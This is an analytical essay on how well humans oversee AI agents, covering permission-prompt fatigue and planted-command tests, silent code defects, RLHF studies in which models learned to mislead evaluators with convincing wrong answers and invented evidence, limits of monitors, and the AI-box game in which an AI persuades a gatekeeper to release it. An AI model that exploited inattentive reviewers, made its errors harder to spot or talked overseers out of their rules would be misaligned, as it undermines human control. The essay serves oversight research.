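| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
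| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier, as the second column shows. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. A rule that blocked a command when either of them objected would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

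In the earlier example, the reviewer let through two of the ten bad proposals among 10,000. A reviewer as inattentive as these testers would let through eight or nine.

Anthropic says the testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fading attention, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group or how it chose when to insert the planted command. If quick workers were more likely to get the command late, the late group would contain more hasty people from the start.

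Even at the start of a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which a decline in attention over the session can't explain. They may have approved so many because dangerous commands were rare, because they trusted the agent, or because of a habit formed in earlier work. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

The test conditions could also have produced the low figure. Testers in an environment built for a study have no files to lose, so approving a destructive command may be a reasonable way to get on with a paid task. A programmer connected to a company's live database should be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones are often less obvious. Those two conditions would have raised the figure, and this study doesn't show whether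 they outweighed the lack of real stakes.

A more basic gap is that Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for either the testers or the classifier in the experiment. This matters for the classifier, but hardly for the testers, who plainly weren't blocking everything. The only relevant number comes from an earlier test. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

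### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's other main argument is that the high approval rate for permission prompts suggests many users click through them by reflex. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It grants, however, that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't establish this, because we would also need to know how many requests deserved rejection. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than the users did. Two reviewers could also both approve 97% while differing in how carefully they read. One might catch every dangerous command and reject another 2.9% for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the work done differently. The other might reject 3% at random without reading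 anything, and would catch only 3% of the dangerous commands.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have made fewer bad requests. The mix of users could have changed too, since some people stopped using manual approval.

The planted commands provide a miss rate, which can't be worked out from the approval rate alone. The previous section measured the value of an approval by dividing the miss rate by the share of sound proposals that a reviewer accepts. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve about 97% of all requests. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.89, which is only a rough guide because the figures come from different groups. An approval would then reduce the odds that a command is dangerous by about a tenth.

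Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of single commands but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The higher rate for plans rules out the idea that users accept whatever appears on the screen. It also fits the rarity effect, since someone who often finds fault with plans has a reason to keep reading them.

But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Users may reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they thought of a better idea while reading it, and asking for another version takes little effort. Most single commands are small steps in work the user has already agreed to. The difference in rejection rates would show inattention only if commands deserved rejection about as often as plans do, which seems unlikely.

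Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance. For 5% of users the rule covered every shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow almost as much in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Some of these users may be working on machines where nothing valuable can break, but many have evidently decided that answering prompts isn't worth the trouble.

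Two other studies suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

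Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The same announcement says that business customers who adopted the automatic mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat of the experiment, with real projects and a measured false rejection rate. It is a weaker reason to doubt the main finding, since even quite large errors in the method would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

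### Does reviewing make people worse reviewers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond temporary fatigue. Good oversight needs subject knowledge, an understanding of what the agent is doing and a habit of questioning it. People keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does for them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and cockpits as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in exactly the situations the system can't handle.

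Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can also change the AI. If a developer trains the AI with approval as a sign of success, it learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find even less to question, and their approvals become an even poorer signal. The previous section's example of an AI that submits the draft most likely to pass shows how much such selection could raise the miss rate.

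The argument is plausible, but its support is uneven. There is good evidence for automation bias, while the evidence for lasting skill loss from AI agents is newer and includes people's own reports of losing touch with their work and a brain-activity study of essay writers. Nobody has followed a group of reviewers for a year and measured whether their miss rate rises. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possible failure and don't claim to have observed it.

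The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a long sequence of steps that the person also has to keep in mind. The paper lists many remedies, including planted errors and compulsory breaks, and recommends using several together, but it tests none of them. Any evidence that they work has to come from other sources.

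### Asking less often

The obvious response is to send people fewer requests, so that each one gets more attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A program scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer is perfect for the first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

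r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each request beyond C therefore lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 requests. If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If the program sends only the riskiest 64%, the figure falls to 42%, even though some dangerous actions skip review. A reviewer with more stamina, with C at 50, does best when the program sends the riskiest 72%.

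Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The curve also starts too high, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, when they should have been fresh. If that was the best they could do, preventing fatigue would raise a late-session reviewer's catch rate from 5% to 17%, and about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through.

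An experiment on people gives the idea little support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven unwanted ones. A third wrote four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask.

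People who answered all 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions, and those who answered ten blocked 53.9%. People who set their own rules received 10.9 requests on average and blocked about 40%, which was 20.1 points less than the first group after adjustment. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so because the person approved them when asked, not because a rule let them through. Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule.

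The study hardly tested fatigue, so it doesn't refute the case for fewer requests. A session lasted about eleven minutes, and 18 requests are few compared with what a programmer gets in a day. Unwanted actions also weren't rare, making up more than a third of the total. Some were harmless enough that people may have welcomed them. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Recruitment also stopped being random towards the end, when Yan added people only to the group with its own rules. The study does show that cutting the number of prompts nearly in half doesn't by itself make people stricter about those that remain.

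The agent could also ask less often if it finished a logical unit of work and then showed all the changes together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. People rejected 39% of plans, so they may engage more with larger proposals. But a single lapse in attention would then let a whole batch of changes through.

### Automatic screening in place of approval

Anthropic's solution is to stop asking people for routine approvals. The strongest evidence for this is the experiment with planted commands, which involved real people. The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in these sessions. It found a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in automatic mode. Because users chose their own mode and only flagged sessions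 were included, the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and what the safety systems flag.

The classifier's record on real cases is less impressive than its 89%. In the earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of the 52 dangerous actions Anthropic had collected from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused permission, so attentive people were catching at least some of what the classifier might miss. Anthropic wrote that the automatic mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

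These statements are consistent with the 13.6% figure. The classifier does better than people who click through prompts, but probably not better than people who read each one carefully. An operator choosing between the classifier and human review needs to know how carefully its reviewers read prompts on a busy afternoon, and few operators have measured this.

Screening at large scale leaves people a very small role. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers monitor the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million of the total. This is monitoring rather than approval before each action, but it shows where the same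 pressure of volume leads. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to hand its review to more AI.

If the monitor works, real problems make up a larger share of the cases people see, which should make their remaining work easier by reducing the rarity effect. But the reviewers at Anthropic choose from cases that AI has already filtered and summarised, which makes automation bias more likely.

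A program can also advise the reviewer without taking over the decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation for each case. The researchers had computed the ratings from three other AI models. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so the gain may have come from better attention or from the three extra opinions. A physician may also defer to the traffic light when it is wrong.

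### Planted faults and breaks

Operators can test their reviewers' attention by planting known faults in the stream of proposals, as Anthropic did once per tester. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a different task or retraining. The method works even when reviewers don't realize that their attention has slipped.

Planting faults is a sound way to measure how often reviewers miss them, though it takes many trials. A reviewer who misses four of 20 planted faults could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so a firm would get a useful estimate for its team much sooner than for any one person. No one has directly tested whether planting faults improves the performance of people who approve an AI's actions. The rarity effect gives a reason to expect some benefit, because planting faults makes them more common.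 In Wolfe and colleagues' study, volunteers' miss rate for tools was about half as high when one image in ten contained a tool as when one in a hundred did.

To bring the share of faults to one in ten, a team that gets 100 real requests a day, with one in a thousand of them bad, would need to plant about 11 faulty ones every day. These extra requests add to reviewers' fatigue, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score instead of for safety.

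The evidence for breaks is older and comes from a different task. Mackworth's watchers kept their performance up by resting every half hour, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for the same reason. Breaks are easy to try, but if Anthropic's figures are typical, breaks address only the fall from 17% to 5% and not the larger problem, which is present from the start.

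### Giving a reason before approving

A prompt can also make thoughtless approval harder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, or to answer a short question, such as what assumption their approval depends on. Psychologists call these prompts cognitive forcing functions because the person must think before proceeding.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested these functions on 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that showed its plan along with a draft. Before accepting the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance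 the most, without adding mental load. Doing both may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. People found the what-if questions more helpful, even though those questions reduced overreliance less, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which safeguard to install.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which forcing people to think first reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three ways of forcing people to think all failed to reduce bias, particularly among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

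Asking people to justify their decisions has had some success in trials, but mainly with a small number of substantial decisions. A reviewer who has to justify fifty commands in an afternoon may soon type the same few words each time. Mitchell and colleagues would ask for justification only at high-stakes moments, which limits the repetition, but a person or program then has to recognise those moments before the reviewer sees them.

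## Proposals that reviewers cannot judge

Rest and fewer prompts can help reviewers who have stopped reading, but they do little for an engineer who reads every page of the bulldozer design and still can't tell whether the steering will hold. The engineer may lack the knowledge, time or evidence to judge it. How serious this problem is depends on the proposal, because some are far easier to check than others.

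### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose an operator asks an oracle for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone working by hand could try dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. If the oracle answers "83 and 97", a single multiplication confirms it. The difference in effort between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly as the numbers get larger. No known method lets an ordinary computer factorise a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, yet the same computer can multiply the two factors almost instantly.

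Similarly, a person who could never have solved a sudoku can check a finished one by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are unchanged. In both cases, the full standard of correctness can be stated in one sentence, and the answer contains everything needed to apply it. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the oracle or understand how it found the answer.

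A long program is harder to judge because it has to work on every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Reviewers therefore test a few cases and reason about the rest, which can take longer than writing the function themselves.

People may not agree on what would count as success for an economic plan. The evidence also arrives years after the approval, mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened since. If an oracle claims that a new coating for the bulldozer won't harm fish downstream in thirty years, the reviewer has nothing to compare the claim with when making the decision.

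A proposal can be easy to check in some parts and hard to check in others. If an agent returns a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, a reviewer can quickly confirm that each one contains tuna, but would have to search the site again to confirm that the list is complete.

### Errors that produce no warning

A silent defect is an error that leaves the output looking correct and produces no visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted such defects in the work of a coding agent. Their 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each used the agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect, and two failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants had to get each function to pass the checks before handing it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered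 only basic functionality.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected when a comment points to the fault. They found and repaired the silent defects in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

| What happened with the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Only general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
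| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to find one. In one task, a function that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero, but a reviewer has to suspect a problem with refunds before thinking of that test.

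Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the one they caught. An operator may therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

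Programmers with more expertise repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowledge of the subject appears to matter more than familiarity with the tool. Even the advanced programmers left more than two in five of the defects unrepaired.

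Feedback may also help. After the first three functions, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of the improvement. At work, reviewers rarely get such feedback, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

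These rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants repaired 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The functions were also short and the stakes were low, and one participant said the tasks didn't seem to deserve much effort. The experiment is better evidence about how checking fails than about how often it would fail in a company.

### A clearer display made reviewers more confident

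One possible remedy is to show reviewers more clearly what the AI did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and keeps a log of its steps.

In one task in the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

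The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows whether the steps make sense in outline, but the error is often in how the agent carried out one of them.

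For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

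The reported averages imply that both of those extra correct judgments were about sound answers. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, a miss rate of 46%, but their average confidence when accepting a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. When they did catch an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271.

The study had too few participants to rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy, and the increase in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. A plausible reason the new display didn't help people catch errors is that it made the agent's claims easier to read without testing them. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement.

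### Shortcuts and volume

Professional developers face the same difficulty with much larger programs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day, and twelve worked for the same company as the researchers. Several said that code they hadn't written was harder to understand, and that the agent produced a lot of it. Asking the agent to fix one mistake added to the work, because the agent might change other parts of the program, so they had to review everything again.

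The developers used easier checks in place of a full review. They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent. One developer who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier had released a feature written in it after reviewing all the lines and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two similar models may make the same mistake.

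Each of these shortcuts can save time without much harm when errors are obvious, but silent defects get past them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the automatic checks, so a developer who relied on those checks alone would have caught none. Interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail in practice. Some developers were also much stricter. One reported reading and approving every line of serious work, because colleagues would ask exactly what the code did.

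Reviewers are more tempted to take shortcuts as the number of changes grows. If agents double the number of changes a team submits and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets half as much time. A manager might look for reassurance in the share of changes that reviewers accept and the share that the team later reverts, or withdraws after finding a problem. If neither share moves, the reviewers seem to have kept up.

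But the acceptance and revert rates can barely change while review gets much worse. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes a month, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers miss 40 of the faulty ones. Half of those 40 cause a visible problem, so the team reverts 20 changes, or 2% of submissions. The next year, the team submits 2,000 changes a month, 200 of them faulty, and hurried reviewers miss 120. If only a third of these cause a visible problem, the team reverts 40, which is again 2%. If reviewers accept all the sound changes in both years, the acceptance rate rises only from 94% to 96%, but the number of faulty changes that enter the product unnoticed each month rises from 20 to 80.

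The same figures could come from a team whose review has not gotten worse. The manager would need a random audit of accepted changes, like the one proposed for an oracle's answers, to tell the two cases apart.

### Training on approval

The errors discussed so far were accidental or planted, but an AI's training can also make its errors harder to see. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If the people rating the outputs can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, the training can't favor the correct one.

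The earlier symbols for the base rate (p), miss rate (m) and false rejection rate (f) make the incentive explicit. The share of outputs that people approve is:

(1 − p)(1 − f) + pm

Training can raise this share by making fewer outputs wrong, which lowers p, or by making the wrong ones more convincing, which raises m. Cutting p by one percentage point adds 1 − f − m points to the approval rate, while raising m by one point adds p points. If a model is wrong half the time (p = 0.5) and reviewers reject 10% of its correct answers (f = 0.1) and miss 40% of its wrong ones (m = 0.4), each change adds half a point. Improving accuracy adds less as reviewers become easier to convince. At a miss rate of 60%, cutting p by one point adds only 0.3 points, while raising m by one point still adds 0.5.

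In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real training follows this path, using two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people experienced in such reading had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program. The researchers compared people's judgments of outputs from before and after the training. The table shows the miss rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

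| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, people approved more of the models' outputs, although the models had barely become more accurate. People spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the extra approvals. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. Its arguments about the stories were more consistent and sometimes cited invented evidence.

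Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed how much of this would result from ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off so early that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories at all, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but had no way to check whether they were correct.

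They then reran the version that used chatbot users' preferences, with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the missing-story conditions back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

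Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their analysis, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect in that task. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that the design is realistic because many companies can't afford to train on long texts and real reviewers don't have time to read a long source either.

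The critics have the better case about ordinary training, because a developer who noticed that a reward model lacked access to the evidence would normally fix the problem. But the reply matters for containment, because people who consult an oracle about questions they can't answer themselves are in much the same position as a judge without the story. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the incentive, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products. Their rerun suggests that training on approval can improve accuracy when the judge has access to the evidence, but it doesn't show the same for proposals where reviewers have no evidence to consult.

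### A second model that looks for faults

A critic model is an AI that reads a proposal and points out possible errors to the reviewer. Its advantage over a better summary is that it can name a specific fault, which the reviewer can often check even when they can't tell whether the program is correct. Finding the refund error took a good idea, for example, but anyone can confirm it by running the one test that exposes it.

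False alarms limit this benefit. When bad proposals are rare, most of a critic's warnings will be false, just as most of a reviewer's rejections are. In the running example, a critic that flags 90% of the bad proposals and 5% of the sound ones would raise about 500 false alarms to find nine faults. The work may be worthwhile if false alarms are as easy to dismiss as real faults are to confirm. But if each false alarm takes an hour to study, the reviewer will soon start dismissing warnings unread.

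The human reviewers and the judge model that graded business tasks, described earlier, show how large the trade-off can be. If their mistakes were independent and either could block a task, only about 5% of the failures would pass, compared with 13% for the model alone. But they would also block about 60% of the tasks that the agent had completed properly. A critic avoids some of these mistaken blocks if it only advises and leaves the decision to a person, as the traffic-light ratings did in the trial with physicians.

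AI critics may do worse on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance for reviewers hasn't tested it on such errors. A critic may also share the blind spots of the AI it reviews, as similar oracles might share each other's. Some participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues asked the agent to check its own code, without saying what to look for. In a log, this looks like verification, but it adds little independent judgment.

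### Is perfect checking mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes a broader argument that no reviewer, human or machine, could ever do this job perfectly. It draws on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer at all. The argument has four premises.

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program, R, on an input, D, that describes the state of the world, and its output affects the world.
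2. R can imitate any other program, and D can include any input to that program.
3. R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people and finishes in a finite time.
4. To contain the machine, a control procedure must block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise. The procedure must always finish and must be right in every case.

The proof then uses a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing published in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

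For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful operation. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step, so it harms people exactly when T stops. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such procedure exists. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment in this strict sense is impossible.

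The proof is sound, but it covers only a single procedure that has to handle every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but grants that they can already fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

The fourth premise is also much stricter than a checkpoint needs, because it requires both a miss rate and a false rejection rate of zero. A reviewer who rejects every program they can't show to be safe could have a miss rate of zero, but would waste some good programs. The theorem allows this. It implies only that such a reviewer will always reject some harmless programs if they have to deal with every possible program.

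Operators can, however, limit the kinds of programs they accept. They can require the bulldozer's engine software to repeat each step no more than a fixed number of times, which guarantees that it stops. They can also ask for answers that contain no program, such as the two factors of 8,051. In both cases, the reviewer judges the proposal and doesn't have to predict everything the AI's own program might do, which the theorem shows is impossible in general.

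Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that mathematical methods can verify restricted classes of programs, and mention train scheduling as one use. But they argue that people would want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they consider too broad for those restrictions. This is a judgment about what people will want from AI, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem. It may still be right about economic plans, because a reviewer could know that every program involved will stop and still have no precise definition of harm to check the plan against.

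## Whether an AI can talk its reviewer round

A reviewer who approves a bad bulldozer design by mistake is still trying to follow the rules, whereas a reviewer who has been persuaded grants something they know the rules forbid. Suppose the construction firm never lets its oracle connect to the factory's computers. The oracle writes that a valve in last month's bulldozers may fail and kill a driver, and that it could fix their software tonight if the engineer plugged in a network cable. The engineer doesn't need to work out whether this is true, because the rule forbids the connection either way, but might still decide that this case deserves an exception.

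*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that good intentions do not protect a reviewer from being persuaded to release an advanced oracle. The oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease, and could find the argument that makes releasing it seem right to that particular person. The paper describes a machine far more advanced than any that existed when it was published. The evidence so far comes from a role-playing game, experiments on political opinions and charity, and a few incidents.

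### The AI-box experiment

People told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, that they could always say no to an AI in a box, whatever it typed. He responded by offering to play the AI in a private text chat while the other person played the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. He would pay them $10 if he failed to persuade them in a conversation of at least two hours. He played the first game in March 2002 and a second, for $20, that July, then wrote a full set of rules.

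Under these rules, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting a dangerous blueprint accepted, even if a real AI could obviously use the blueprint to escape. The game therefore tests only persuasion, not whether a gatekeeper would approve something dangerous by mistake.

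The AI player may lie and may use any argument, but can't offer money or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

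*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of his five games. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, since Yudkowsky said he played only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. Such people may be unusually determined, or unusually interested in clever arguments about AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

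The stakes were also tiny, which could bias the result in either direction. In a discussion titled *ai box role plays*, one participant argues that a real gatekeeper should be harder to convince because the outcome matters. Another says that a player who wants to win can ignore everything at stake in the story, while a real gatekeeper might come to believe that opening the box would do more good than harm. Both effects seem plausible, and the games can't separate them.

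Having a human play the AI has a similar problem, because the human player could invent the results of every test. A real engineer can run the bulldozer's software in a simulator that the oracle doesn't control, and can stop for the night and ask a colleague. So a human player's success may not be a lower limit on a superintelligent machine's, even though the machine should be more persuasive than any person.

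Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and claim it would never have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the argument would work on a trained reviewer, or training reviewers to resist it. If the players reported honestly, the games show that someone who has resolved to refuse can still give in, but they give almost no idea of how often this happens.

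Later repetitions add a little evidence. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, so one gatekeeper held out and one didn't. Tuxedage then changed the rules so that a gatekeeper can no longer answer every message with a single letter or browse the web during the game, both of which would make refusing much easier. Another player describes a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

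*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reports that the AI player seems to win about half the time, and describes this as surprising because the other player can win by simply saying no. The estimate is an impression rather than a count, and it may be too high because a player who was talked round has a better story to publish than one who refused for two hours.

### How persuasive current systems are

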